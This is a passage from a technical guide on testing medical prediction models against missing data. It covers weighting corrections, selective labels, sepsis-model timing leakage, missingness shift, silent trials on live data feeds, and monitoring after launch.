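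Similar complete cases can be hard to find. In that study, 6,324 ultrasound studies came from patients who had an ECG at some time, but only 1,678 were done within 24 hours of one. The study also required a hospital admission, which supplied the patient's age, sex and race, and this left 1,208.

Bui and colleagues also propose sorting the errors that deletion causes into "loud" and "silent" ones. An ejection fraction of 40% or less marks one type of heart failure, so a doctor may check a predicted value close to 40%. Wrong predictions close to 40% are therefore "loud", and those far from it are "silent". On simulated data, losing the ultrasound reduced accuracy three times as much as losing the ECG, but the silent share of the resulting errors was about the same (31% and 32%). The average loss in accuracy therefore does not show how many of the errors a doctor could catch.

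### Inverse probability weighting

A hospital may also want to know how the model would do if every patient had the input, for example before it buys a second scanner. Inverse probability weighting estimates this from the patients who do have it:

1. List the facts, recorded for everyone, that affect who has the input and how well the model does. Call them c.
2. Using all patients, fit a model for e(c), the chance that a patient with facts c has a complete record. Logistic regression is the usual choice.
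3. Give each complete patient the weight w = 1/e(c). If one in four patients of a certain kind has a scan, each of them stands for four.
4. Calculate the weighted mean loss, Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ. For AUROC, count each pair of patients wᵢwⱼ times.
5. Check that the weighted patients match the whole group on c, and calculate the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².
6. Bootstrap the whole procedure, including the model in step 2.

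The weights cancel the selection because only a fraction e(c) of patients with facts c contribute a loss, and each contribution counts 1/e(c) times. But weighting makes the estimate less precise. With weights for severity, the 500 scanned patients in Hospital A give the same precision as 450 equally weighted ones, and the 500 in Hospital B give the same precision as 300.

The method assumes MAR and positivity. Under MAR, patients with the same c are alike in everything that affects the loss, whether or not they have the input. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of a complete record. An evaluator can partly check positivity by looking for values of e(c) near zero, but the data cannot confirm MAR.

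Choi and colleagues built their ICYM2I method on these weights. They tested it on the simulated records from the complete-case example, where the first input affects which half go missing. The table adds two more rules for the outcome and gives the AUROC of each input alone.

| The outcome occurs when | All records: input 1, input 2 | Complete records only | Complete records, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
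| Both inputs are 1 (AND) | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.93 | 0.83, 0.85 |
| At least one is 1 (OR) | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.95, 0.77 | 0.85, 0.82 |
| Exactly one is 1 (XOR) | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.52, 0.80 | 0.53, 0.49 |

In the XOR row, neither input predicts the outcome by itself, but the second appears to be a good predictor in the complete records. This is because the first input is 1 in about 80% of those records, and the outcome is then the opposite of the second input. Weighting removes the second input's apparent predictive value.

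They also measured each input's value with partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two inputs carry about an outcome into a part both share, a part unique to each, and a part that appears only when they are combined. For the AND rule, one input seemed to have 0.44 bits of unique information in the complete records, compared with 0.05 or less for either input in the full data. The published table lists the 0.44 under the first input, but a direct calculation assigns it to the second, which is consistent with the AUROCs, so the two columns appear to be swapped. After weighting, each input had 0.03 bits of unique information.

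All of this worked because the first input, which determined what was missing, was recorded. When Choi and colleagues made missingness depend on the missing value itself (missing not at random, MNAR), weighting had no effect. For the OR rule, the AUROCs were 0.78 and 0.95 both before and after weighting, although the true values are about equal.

In their hospital example, they test whether a chest X-ray helps to detect structural heart disease in patients who already have an ECG. The cohort was 98,397 adults at Columbia University's medical centre who had an ECG and a heart ultrasound within a year of each other. Only 12,587 of them (12.79%) had a chest X-ray. The weights came from a logistic regression on the ECG, age and sex. The X-ray's unique share of the information was about 5% without weighting and 1.8% with it.

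The X-ray's unique information was 0.01 in both analyses. Its share of the total fell because the estimate of shared information rose from 0.10 to 0.48, which is hard to believe. If the figures are in bits, as in the toy example, the corrected total is 0.57 bits. The uncertainty about a disease that 20.56% of patients have is only 0.73 bits, and a model with an AUROC of 0.83 would normally remove about 0.2 bits of it.

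The corrected AUROCs are better evidence for the same conclusion. They were 0.82 for the ECG alone and 0.83 with the X-ray added, a difference no larger than the variation between batches of data. But the weights are probably incomplete, because doctors order chest X-rays for coughs and breathlessness, which the weighting model accounted for only as far as the ECG reflects them. The study also used only X-rays taken from behind, which usually require the patient to stand, so the sickest patients may have had almost no chance of being included.

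### When the outcome is missing too

The direct test requires the correct answer for each patient, and sometimes that answer comes from a medical test that only some patients receive. In the study by Bui and colleagues, the ejection fractions came from the ultrasound itself, so nobody can score the model on patients who never had one.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, or partial verification bias when it affects a diagnostic test. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes the usual cause, which is that doctors are more likely to order the confirming test for patients with a positive first result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model flags 60 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors then order the confirming test for 80% of flagged patients and 10% of the others.

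| | Disease confirmed | Disease ruled out | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model (150) | 48 | 72 | 30 |
| Not flagged (850) | 4 | 81 | 765 |

Among the tested patients, the model seems to find 48 of 52 cases, a sensitivity of 92%, when the true figure is 60%. It also seems to clear only 81 of 153 healthy patients (53%), when the true figure is 90%. Weighting each tested patient by 1/0.8 if flagged and 1/0.1 if not recovers both true values, because here the decision to test depends only on the flag. But the corrected sensitivity relies heavily on the four unflagged cases, each of which counts ten times. One more unflagged case would lower the estimate from 60% to 55%.

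If the model is already in use, its alerts affect who gets the test. An evaluator who ignores this will credit the model for cases doctors found because of its alerts, and will miss most of the cases it failed to flag.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, handle selective labels together with a change of hospital. They write the expected loss in the target hospital as

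E_source[ (p_T(x) / p_S(x)) · (d / π(x)) · ℓ ],

where d is 1 if the patient's outcome is known and 0 if it is not, and π(x) is the chance of knowing it for a patient with characteristics x. The ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x) says how much more common such patients are in the target hospital than in the source. The formula needs no outcomes from the target hospital, but it does assume that similar patients have the same risk in both places.

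Large weights make this estimate unstable, so a second model predicts the loss for every patient, and the weights only correct its errors. Such estimators are called doubly robust because they remain right in large samples if either the weights or the predicted losses are right.

The method was tested on eICU, a database of US intensive care admissions, using a model from one hospital and three target hospitals whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. When the outcomes were simulated, so that the true loss was known, the estimator had the least bias at all three. A second experiment used real laboratory results, such as a raised troponin, which exist only if a clinician ordered the test. For BNP, a marker of heart strain, correcting only for selective testing gave a much lower error estimate than the full correction at two of the three hospitals. The true error is unknown, so this experiment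 shows only that the choice of correction affects the estimate.

Treatment can also hide an outcome. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with this problem in neurological prognosis. It uses the usual metrics for patients whose outcome is certain and expert judgements of the likely outcome for the others. Those judgements are imperfect, so a report should give the two scores separately.

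### Timing: records written after the diagnosis

Real records can also inflate a model's test score because they contain what doctors did once they suspected the illness. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this for the Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model gives each inpatient a risk score every 20 minutes. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and used each patient's highest risk score in each of three periods.

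| Scores included | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of them came before the patient met the criteria. An alert at that stage gives doctors little new information.

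Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because records contain less data early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders before the first sign that sepsis was suspected and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller drop than the Epic model's. This suggests that the Epic model, which includes antibiotics among its inputs, was partly responding to doctors' decisions. A random-drop test would not reveal this, because it leaves most of the orders in place and does not account for when they were made.

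The AUROC of 0.47 may also be too low because the evaluation may have used longer stretches of record for patients without sepsis. These patients stayed for a median of 86 hours, while half of those with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours. With longer records, the highest score for a patient without sepsis would come from many more readings, some of them high by chance.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes this bias. It applied a model trained on American data to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The AUROC was 0.67 using every hourly score and 0.61 using only the score six hours before onset. Cutting the records of patients without sepsis at times matched to the sepsis cases raised the AUROC based on highest scores. Evaluators should match the records this way before comparing the two groups.

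The criteria for sepsis are a poor guide to when doctors would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* found that 153 surveyed clinicians would start antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition. For other illnesses, the evaluator can ask clinicians which orders first show that a doctor suspects the illness, and score only the predictions made before those orders.

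### Natural gaps and a random sweep in one study

Few studies report both real gaps and random deletion. *A Contrastive Variational AutoEncoder for NSCLC Survival Prediction with Missing Modalities* (Zanitti, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) does so for lung cancer, using 475 patients with adenocarcinoma and 446 with squamous cell carcinoma. Every patient had clinical data, but about 15% lacked DNA methylation, 8% lacked gene activity measurements and 3% lacked microscope slides. The model was scored by the C-index, the chance that, of two patients, it gives the higher risk to the one who dies sooner.

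On adenocarcinoma records with their natural gaps, the model had a C-index of 0.651. The researchers then randomly removed between 10% and 90% of the remaining non-clinical inputs in both training and testing. The C-index stayed between 0.637 and 0.667 and was highest with 50% and 70% removed. The researchers describe the model as robust to severe missingness.

The explanation is probably simpler. The sweep never removed the clinical data, and with that data alone the same model scored 0.669, higher than with all inputs. Deleting the other inputs therefore did not lower the score and may even have removed noise. For squamous cell carcinoma, the full model scored slightly higher than the clinical data alone, 0.575 against 0.557, but scores varied by about 0.03 between runs.

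Zanitti and colleagues report one score for all patients, so the natural gaps in their data cannot answer the question either. Only about 14 adenocarcinoma patients would lack slides, or three in each test group, which is far too few to score separately. Pooling the predictions from all the test groups would at least give about 70 patients without methylation data. The evaluator could compare them with similar patients whose methylation data had been deleted.

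### Gaps that affect some groups more than others

*The Multimodal Paradox* examines how missing inputs affect fairness. One of its models predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted, and another predicts whether a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. Randomly deleting inputs lowered the accuracy of both. It also lowered the share of patients flagged and the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the model finds). The study reports these two measures by race and sex and calls their fall a decline in fairness. But if the true positive rate falls equally in every group, the model has become less accurate without becoming less fair, so a test of fairness should report the gap between groups.

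The gap between White patients and other patients depends on which inputs the model uses. For intensive care, a model trained on vital signs alone found 69.4% of cases among White patients and 56.5% among other patients. The gap was smaller with ECGs alone, but that model was almost useless for both groups, finding only 10.3% and 8.1% of cases.

Random deletion also misses the most likely source of unfairness: some groups have fewer tests. Suppose a model finds 80% of cases when a test is on record and 60% when it is not. If 20% of one group and 50% of another lack the test, the model finds 76% of cases in the first group and 70% in the second. Deleting the test at random from 35% of both groups gives 73% for each, which hides the difference. Evaluators should therefore score real records by group as well as by pattern of missing data. Bui and colleagues recommend fixing the groups in advance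 and flagging those with too few patients instead of reporting an unreliable number.

### Sensitivity analysis for what the data cannot show

Every correction above depends on an assumption about people whose data are missing. A sensitivity analysis repeats the correction under a range of assumptions to show how the result changes.

In the confirming-test example, 4 of the 85 tested patients whom the model had not flagged had the disease (4.7%). Weighting assumes that the 765 untested patients have the same rate. Let δ be the rate among the untested divided by the rate among the tested.

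| δ | Cases among the 765 untested patients | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 73% |
| 1 (MAR) | 36 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 54 | 51% |
| 2 | 72 | 44% |

If the hospital requires the model to find at least half of all cases, the model passes until δ reaches about 1.6. Clinicians can judge whether δ could be that high. Doctors usually test the patients who worry them most, which would put δ below 1 and make 60% a cautious estimate. But δ could be above 1 if many of the untested patients were too frail for the test or left before having it.

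The evaluator can also calculate the extremes without δ. If none of the 765 untested patients had the disease, the sensitivity would be 94%, and if all of them did, it would be 7%. That range is too wide to serve as an estimate, but it shows how much the 60% depends on the assumption. Confirming the diagnosis in a random sample of the untested patients, where that is safe, would narrow the range far more than a better weighting model could.

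For more complicated estimators, the evaluator can simulate data in which the assumptions fail by a known amount. Ulichney and Coston did this for their own estimator, violating one assumption at a time. Every method they compared, including their own, became more biased as a hidden variable had more influence on both who was tested and the outcome. The same happened when patients with the same characteristics had different risks in the two hospitals. Their estimator stayed nearly unbiased when some kinds of patient had very little chance of a test. An evaluator with limited time should therefore worry first about unrecorded reasons for testing and differences in risk between hospitals.

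Tests should also report results for a range of cut-off times, because records do not show when a doctor first suspected an illness. In the sepsis study, the Epic model's AUROC was 0.61 for scores before the first order for fluids, 0.55 before the first order for either antibiotics or fluids, 0.53 before the first blood culture, and 0.47 before the earliest of these signs or a lactate test. All four are well below the 0.87 measured on the complete records.

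## Testing for changes in what is recorded after deployment

A model that does well on a hospital's real incomplete records can still fail later if staff start to record different things. The risk is greatest for a model that has learned to use missing inputs to make predictions, because what a missing input indicates depends on how staff order tests.

### A model that learned from absence

*Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) studied VC-MAES, a commercial early warning score that uses age, vital signs and blood tests to predict whether a ward patient will die, have a cardiac arrest or need unplanned intensive care within six hours. The score ran live at a hospital in Daegu, South Korea, but staff could not see it. Of 6,039 hospital stays, 217 included such an event. Lactate was missing in 83% of the stays without an event and 7% of those with one, because doctors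 mostly order the test for patients who worry them.

To measure how much this pattern helps prediction, the researchers trained two small models. The model that used only vital signs and age had an AUROC of 0.831. Adding a yes-or-no flag for whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised it to 0.849. Part of that gain may come from the mix of departments. Obstetrics and gynaecology had 3,862 stays and only 10 events, while internal medicine had 2,177 stays and 207 events. A flag that helps distinguish the two departments would raise AUROC even if doctors' choices within each department had no predictive value.

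The full score fills in a missing test result with the patient's last result or, if there is none, a normal value. Its AUROC was 0.918. AUROC fell to 0.883 when the researchers replaced the normal values with random values near the measured patients' average, and to 0.827 with multiple imputation. The random values caused more false alarms. Among patients without an event, the average score rose from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100, because many of them now had blood results typical of patients whom doctors had chosen to test.

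Sim and colleagues, several of whom work for the company behind the score, conclude that filling gaps with normal values preserves the information in a doctor's decision not to test. But the developers designed the score to receive normal values, and Tsvetanova and colleagues found that switching to another filling method can distort results even when the gaps are completely random.

*Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (Sun, Engelhard and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of handling missing laboratory tests in 105,198 stays at Duke University Hospital. Methods that let a model learn from the absence of a test predicted deterioration better than methods that did not. However, the test set was a random fifth of the same 2014–16 records, so the training and test data reflected the same recording habits.

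### When doctors learn what the model uses

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, uses cholesterol to explain how recording habits can change. A family doctor may not measure it in patients who seem at low risk of heart disease, so a model can learn that a missing value is a good sign. If doctors then learn from the model that cholesterol matters, they may measure it in more patients, and a missing value no longer means the same thing. Choi and colleagues make the related point that hospitals collect a modality more often once research has shown it to be useful. Groenwold expects less change when the model runs inside the record system and doctors see only a warning than when they fill in a score chart that lists the inputs.

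Groenwold illustrated the effect with 20,000 synthetic patients. Each had one predictor that doctors could measure and one risk factor that nobody recorded. About half of the measurements were missing, mostly in patients who had low values of both. The outcome occurred in 34% of patients. He fitted a logistic regression with a missingness indicator to these data, then applied it to new patients under four recording policies.

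| Who is measured in the new data | AUROC | Brier score | Error in the average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patient as before | 0.699 | 0.197 | −0.4 points |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 0.220 | +10.4 points |
| A random half | 0.541 | 0.234 | −2.4 points |
| No one | 0.500 | 0.248 | −15.1 points |

Measuring every patient made the model's predictions worse, even though it had more data. The model had learned to associate being measured with being sicker, so it overestimated risk once healthy patients were measured too.

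The AUROC of 0.541 is what we would expect if the model ranked every measured patient above every unmeasured one. Both patients are measured in a quarter of the pairs, where the AUROC is 0.663. In the other three quarters the model does no better than chance, so the overall AUROC is 0.25 × 0.663 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.541.

Multiple imputation kept an AUROC of 0.663 when a random half was measured, but it used each patient's outcome, which a live model cannot know. A model that gave every unmeasured patient the average risk would have an AUROC of about 0.60 on these data. Against this more realistic baseline, the indicator lowers AUROC by about 0.06, half the loss in the published comparison.

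### Missingness shift

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, use "missingness shift" to mean a change in how data go missing while the patients and their outcomes stay the same. In their example, a regional healthcare provider in the United States had recorded only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, but public health data showed that between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or stadium that did not report to the provider. If the tested patients resembled other adults in the region, between 59% and 84% of those without a recorded vaccination had been vaccinated. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, most patients without a recorded vaccination would soon be unvaccinated, but a model trained on the old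 records would still treat them as if they were like the earlier patients with no recorded vaccination.

The effect of such a change depends on whether the model can tell a missing value from a real "no" or a real zero. Suppose that it can, and that the chance of each mask r depends only on variables x_c that staff record for everyone. Then

P(Y | x_obs, r) = P(r | x_c) P(Y, x_obs) / [P(r | x_c) P(x_obs)] = P(Y | x_obs).

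The factor P(r | x_c), which describes the hospital's recording habits, cancels, so the risk for a given set of recorded values is the same before and after the change. Only the frequency of each set differs. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A model that has learned the right risk for every pattern needs no correction, but a simple model may need retraining with more weight on the patterns that have become common.

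The last step of the formula shows that, under these conditions, the mask adds no information about the outcome beyond the recorded values. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a model that gains accuracy from the fact that a value is missing. Groenwold's simulation is an example, because its missing values depended on a risk factor that nobody recorded.

If the model cannot tell a gap from a real zero, even completely random gaps can do serious damage. In the first example of Zhou and colleagues, two fields hold the same value Z whenever staff fill them in, and the software stores a blank as zero. One might be a measurement that either a nurse or a pharmacist can enter, expressed as the difference from the average. The outcome is Z plus random noise. In the old data, staff leave the first field blank for a share 1 − ε of patients and the second for a share ε. In the new data, these shares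 are reversed. The best linear model on the old data gives the two fields the weights

ε / (1 − ε + ε²) and (1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε²).

With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.11 and 0.99, so the model relies almost entirely on the second field. The table gives the model's squared error as a multiple of the variance of Z, leaving out the noise that no model can predict.

| Fields filled in | Share of old data | Share of new data | Prediction | Squared error |
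|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9% | 9% | 1.10 Z | 0.01 |
| Only the first | 1% | 81% | 0.11 Z | 0.79 |
| Only the second | 81% | 1% | 0.99 Z | 0.00 |
| Neither | 9% | 9% | 0 | 1.00 |

The old model's average error is 0.10 on the old data and 0.73 on the new data, although the new records hold as much information. A linear model fitted to the new data would have an error of 0.10, and predicting the average outcome for everyone would have an error of 1.00. As ε gets smaller, the old model's error on the new data approaches 1.00, reaching 0.97 at ε = 0.01.

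The old model can also do worse than predicting the average. Suppose X₁ is a standard normal variable, X₂ is −3X₁ plus noise, and the outcome is 3X₁ + X₂ plus noise, where the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The effects of X₁ cancel, so the outcome has a variance of only 2. A model trained on complete data learns to predict 3X₁ + X₂. If the hospital then stops recording X₁ and the software sends a zero instead, the model predicts X₂, and its mean squared error is 10, five times the error of predicting the average. Replacing the 3 in both equations with a larger number can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

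Both examples use linear models. In a simulation of the two-field example, Zhou and colleagues found that gradient-boosted trees trained on the old data did as well as trees trained on the new data, probably because trees can learn to use whichever field is filled.

They also propose a correction that needs no outcomes from the new setting. If an entry is non-zero for 60% of old patients and 45% of new ones, the evaluator deletes 1 − 45/60 = 25% of the old entries at random and retrains the model. Random deletion at a single rate per input is the right method here, provided the gaps are random and the patients have not changed. The correction works only when recording has fallen, because nobody can restore entries that staff never made. A separate formula for linear models handles both increases and decreases in recording.

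The corrections did not help on real data. Zhou and colleagues trained models to predict death within 48 hours at one of two hospitals in the eICU database and tested them at the other. AUROCs were 0.593 and 0.576 for the unadjusted models and between 0.511 and 0.556 for the adjusted ones. The hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as in what they recorded, and doctors do not order tests at random.

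### The dispute over missingness indicators

Researchers disagree about whether developers should use indicators. Sperrin and colleagues, as cited by Kamalov, argued in 2020 that a prediction model should perform well on the incomplete data it will receive in use, so developers should train it on data with the same kind of gaps and, in some settings, add indicators. In *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (2020), Sisk, Lin and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on methods that use the presence of data as a predictor. The most common approach, found in 24 articles, was to use indicators or summaries of testing, such as the number of measurements in a day. The reviewers recommend that researchers consider these methods but warn that the models may not transfer to places with different measurement protocols.

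In their editorial *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method*, van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons (2020) are more sceptical. The main reason for caution is the problem Groenwold describes in his own paper, that an indicator is only as stable as the recording behaviour behind it.

The two sides are partly trying to estimate different probabilities, which Catoire and colleagues distinguish: the risk given the recorded values and the mask, and the risk given the recorded values alone. Indicators help a model predict the risk given both, which changes when recording habits change. But ignoring the mask can also cause errors, because the usual methods may fail to recover the risk given the recorded values alone if the gaps depend on unrecorded facts. The fact that a record is complete can be informative too. In the brain-injury example, a model trained only on patients who could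 name their medicines would probably underestimate the risk for others.

Whether an indicator is worth using also depends on how much it improves the model. Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, note that recent work found little benefit from indicators when each patient has only one set of measurements. Suppose that an indicator raises AUROC by 0.018 while recording habits stay the same, as the flag did in Daegu, and lowers it by 0.06 if they change, as in Groenwold's simulation. The indicator is then worth using only if the chance of a change is below 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.06), or about 23%. The two figures come from very different data, but an evaluator can make the same calculation with figures from the target hospital.

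### Training and testing under different recording policies

To get those figures, the evaluator lists the policies the hospital might plausibly adopt. For a lactate test, these could be current practice, testing every patient on arrival, testing only when a protocol calls for it, and not testing because a machine is out of service. The evaluator then trains the model under each policy, once with indicators and once without, and tests every version under every policy. Four policies give 16 combinations for the model with indicators and 16 for the model without.

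An evaluator can easily imitate a policy of recording less by deleting values. To imitate a policy of recording more, the evaluator needs data from patients who have already been tested more widely, perhaps in one department or during a research study. Deleting values from these patients' records can then imitate all the other policies. The deletions must follow the real reasons for not testing, as far as they are known.

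The report should give the results for unchanged policies and the worst result among the changed ones. Each result should include the average predicted risk and the observed rate, because AUROC doesn't measure whether predicted risks are too high or too low. In Groenwold's simulation, when everyone was measured, the indicator model had the same AUROC as a model built on complete data (0.663), but its predictions were about 10 points too high.

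If an input is inexpensive to collect, the hospital can prevent missing values after deployment by requiring staff to enter it before the model runs. In that case, Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend multiple imputation for any gaps in the development and test data.

### Splitting records by date and by site

Testing on a real change in recording gives better evidence than testing on a hypothetical one. If a hospital introduced a new intake form in March 2024, the evaluator can train the model on records from before that date and test it on records from after it. A random split would put records from both periods in the training data, so it would not show how the model performs after a change it has not seen.

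A drop in performance after the date could have other causes, such as a new group of patients. Training a second model on the later records helps interpret the drop. If the second model does much better than the original on other patients from the same period, the link between inputs and outcomes has changed, and the evaluator can check which inputs' missing rates have changed. If both models do badly, the later patients are probably harder to predict.

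The outcome can change as well as the inputs. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found that predicted risks drifted away from observed rates for delirium and sepsis. The researchers suggest this may be because the labels for both came from discharge codes, which vary with coding practice. The labels for kidney injury came from a fixed rule that uses laboratory values.

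Splitting the data by site tests whether the model still works at a hospital that records data differently. The evaluator trains the model on all sites but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each site. Hospitals can differ greatly in what they record. The Daegu hospital, for example, assesses patients' level of consciousness only in intensive care, so VC-MAES received the normal value for every ward patient. *Targeted validation* (2022) uses the term "validation gap" for the difference between the place where a model was tested and the place that will use it. It suggests measuring the gap with a classifier trained to distinguish the two groups of patients. If that classifier also receives the masks, it will detect differences in recording.

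### Silent trials on the live data feed

Data splits still use archived records, which can differ from what a model receives in real time. In a silent trial, the model runs on the live feed and stores its predictions, but clinicians don't see them.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that ran for almost a year at the University of Michigan. The model predicts each day whether an inpatient will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The team had trained it on 175,934 stays from a research database, which receives data between a day and a week late. For the trial, they built a faster feed with a delay of less than eight hours. When the trial ended, they extracted the same patients' data again from the research database and scored the model a second time.

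| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The second extraction separates the effect of time (found by comparing the two years in the research database) from the effect of the live feed (found by comparing the two versions of the 2020–21 data). AUROC fell by 0.011 overall, because the live feed lowered it by 0.016 and time raised it by 0.005. Nearly all of the worsening in the Brier score came from time.

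Neither comparison is very firm. Only 188 of the 26,864 patients in the trial had the infection, and the 95% interval for the overall fall in AUROC ran from −0.033 to 0.056. The researchers resampled each dataset separately, but resampling the same patients in the live and archived versions together would probably have given a narrower interval for the effect of the feed. The Brier scores are also very poor for such a rare outcome, since predicting 0.7% for everyone would score about 0.007. The model's outputs were therefore far too high to read as risks, and the change in the Brier score mainly reflects a further rise in those outputs.

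Of the model's 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, 77% differed between the live and archived versions on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences affected performance, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the archived version. In the first half of the trial, this raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 for medication history and to 0.774 for current medications. Replacing laboratory results made almost no difference.

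Some of these differences were faults in the new feed. For example, it processed ward codes differently from the research database, which using the same code for both would fix. Others arose because records change after staff enter them. Doctors often cancel or alter drug orders, so the team switched to records of the drugs that patients received. Flags for abnormal laboratory results could appear up to a day after the result itself. Because the inputs were yes-or-no features, a late entry may have reached the model as a "no", much as a missing vaccination record does.

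The feed also failed on 10 of 356 days, and the model produced no scores on those days. Of the 46 patients whose live and archived scores differed by at least 0.5, 41 had many days affected by the failures. A random-drop test would not reproduce such a failure, because it removes the same data for every patient in the hospital at once.

More recent trials show similar falls. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. In a three-month silent run from May to July 2025, it processed 884 notes and reached an F1 of 0.76, performing worse than it had on archived notes. It agreed with human reviewers on the severity grade in 62% of notes. The researchers attribute the fall to changes in how staff write notes and in the mix of patients. Re-extracting the same notes from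 the archive, as in Michigan, would test whether the live feed also contributed.

Silent trials should also score predictions made at different stages of a stay. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (2022) scored live models at the end of the admission day, when records were sparse, and again on the day of discharge. The early score is usually more relevant because there is still time to act on the prediction.

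A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the model, because they do not see its scores. They have no reason to change what they measure, so the feedback that Groenwold describes can begin only after launch. One way to look for it is to switch the model on in some wards before others and compare how often staff order each input.

### Monitoring after launch

After launch, the hospital can track which inputs are missing long before it knows whether the predictions were right. At the Michigan rate, it would see about 16 infections a month, too few for a useful AUROC, but it would collect more than 2,000 masks (records of which inputs are missing).

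Monitoring needs both daily and monthly checks. A daily count of the patients who have each input will detect a broken feed. A monthly comparison of pattern frequencies with those in the test data will detect slower changes, and the distance D from the section on synthetic masks can summarise that comparison in one number.

The hospital should set alarm limits before launch. Suppose that 60% of 2,000 patients a month normally have a lactate result. The standard deviation of this share from chance alone is about 1.1 percentage points, so limits set at three standard deviations would raise an alarm below 56.7% or above 63.3%. With 20 inputs checked every month, chance would cause fewer than one false alarm a year on average. Seasons and staff changes also move the share, so limits based on the hospital's past months are better than limits based on chance alone.

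The frequencies of missing-data patterns can stay the same while the mix of patients within each pattern changes. In the example of the two hospitals that each lack half of their CT scans, if hospital A adopted hospital B's habits, the pattern frequencies would stay the same and D would be zero. But the share of severe cases among patients without a CT would rise from 4% to 36%, and the model's error rate from 6.8% to 11.2%. The monitor should therefore also track severity and age within each common pattern and, once outcomes are known, compare the predicted and observed risk in each.

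An alarm should trigger a defined retest, in which the evaluator runs the model on the most recent incomplete records, scores it separately for each pattern of missing data and compares the results with those from before launch. Planned changes, such as a new form, a different laboratory panel or an upgrade of the record system, should trigger the same retest even without an alarm. If the predicted risks are wrong by a similar amount for everyone, adjusting the model's baseline may be enough. If they are wrong only for patients with certain patterns, the hospital will probably need to retrain the model.

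A hospital can test on its own archive whether such alarms give useful warning. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025) describes a design for this using the MIMIC-IV records. Without using outcomes, the researchers measured how the data changed over time. They also measured how the accuracy of models that predict death changed over the same period, and tested whether the two were associated. A hospital that repeats this with its masks can drop the measures that did not change with accuracy and set its limits on the ones that did.

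## Reporting robustness to missing data

Hospitals may act on what an evaluator writes about these tests. It is easy to claim more than the tests show, for example by presenting a random-drop score as evidence of robustness to missing data in general.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

The table pairs common claims with the least evidence that supports each one.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
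|---|---|
| The system runs without this input | A run under every missingness pattern, with gaps marked as the hospital's software marks them, and a check that each output is usable |
| The model uses this input | Worse predictions when another patient's input replaces it, or a clear gain over a model trained without it |
| Losing this input costs a stated amount of accuracy | Results with and without the input on the same patients, all of whom had it, with an interval for the difference |
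| Model 1 handles random gaps better than model 2 | The same patients and masks for both models, equal tuning, and an interval for the difference |
| The model tolerates this kind of noise up to a stated level | A corruption sweep on an input that the model demonstrably uses, with levels measured in the hospital's own data |
| The model copes with gaps like this hospital's | Masks that follow the hospital's audit, test patients weighted to its case mix, and a check of the masks against real ones |
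| The model performed this well at this hospital | Real incomplete records, cut off at the moment of prediction, with results for each common pattern |
| Performance holds at this hospital | All of the evidence in the row above, a silent trial on the live data feed, and monitoring with a defined retest |

Evidence for a later claim does not always cover an earlier one. If a hospital's scanner has never been out of service for a whole day, its archive has no example of a full-day outage, so only deleting scans from the data can show whether the system would keep running during one. The last claim also needs a date, because a silent trial reflects how staff recorded data while it ran.

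### What a report must state

A reader needs the following facts to decide which row of the table a result belongs in.

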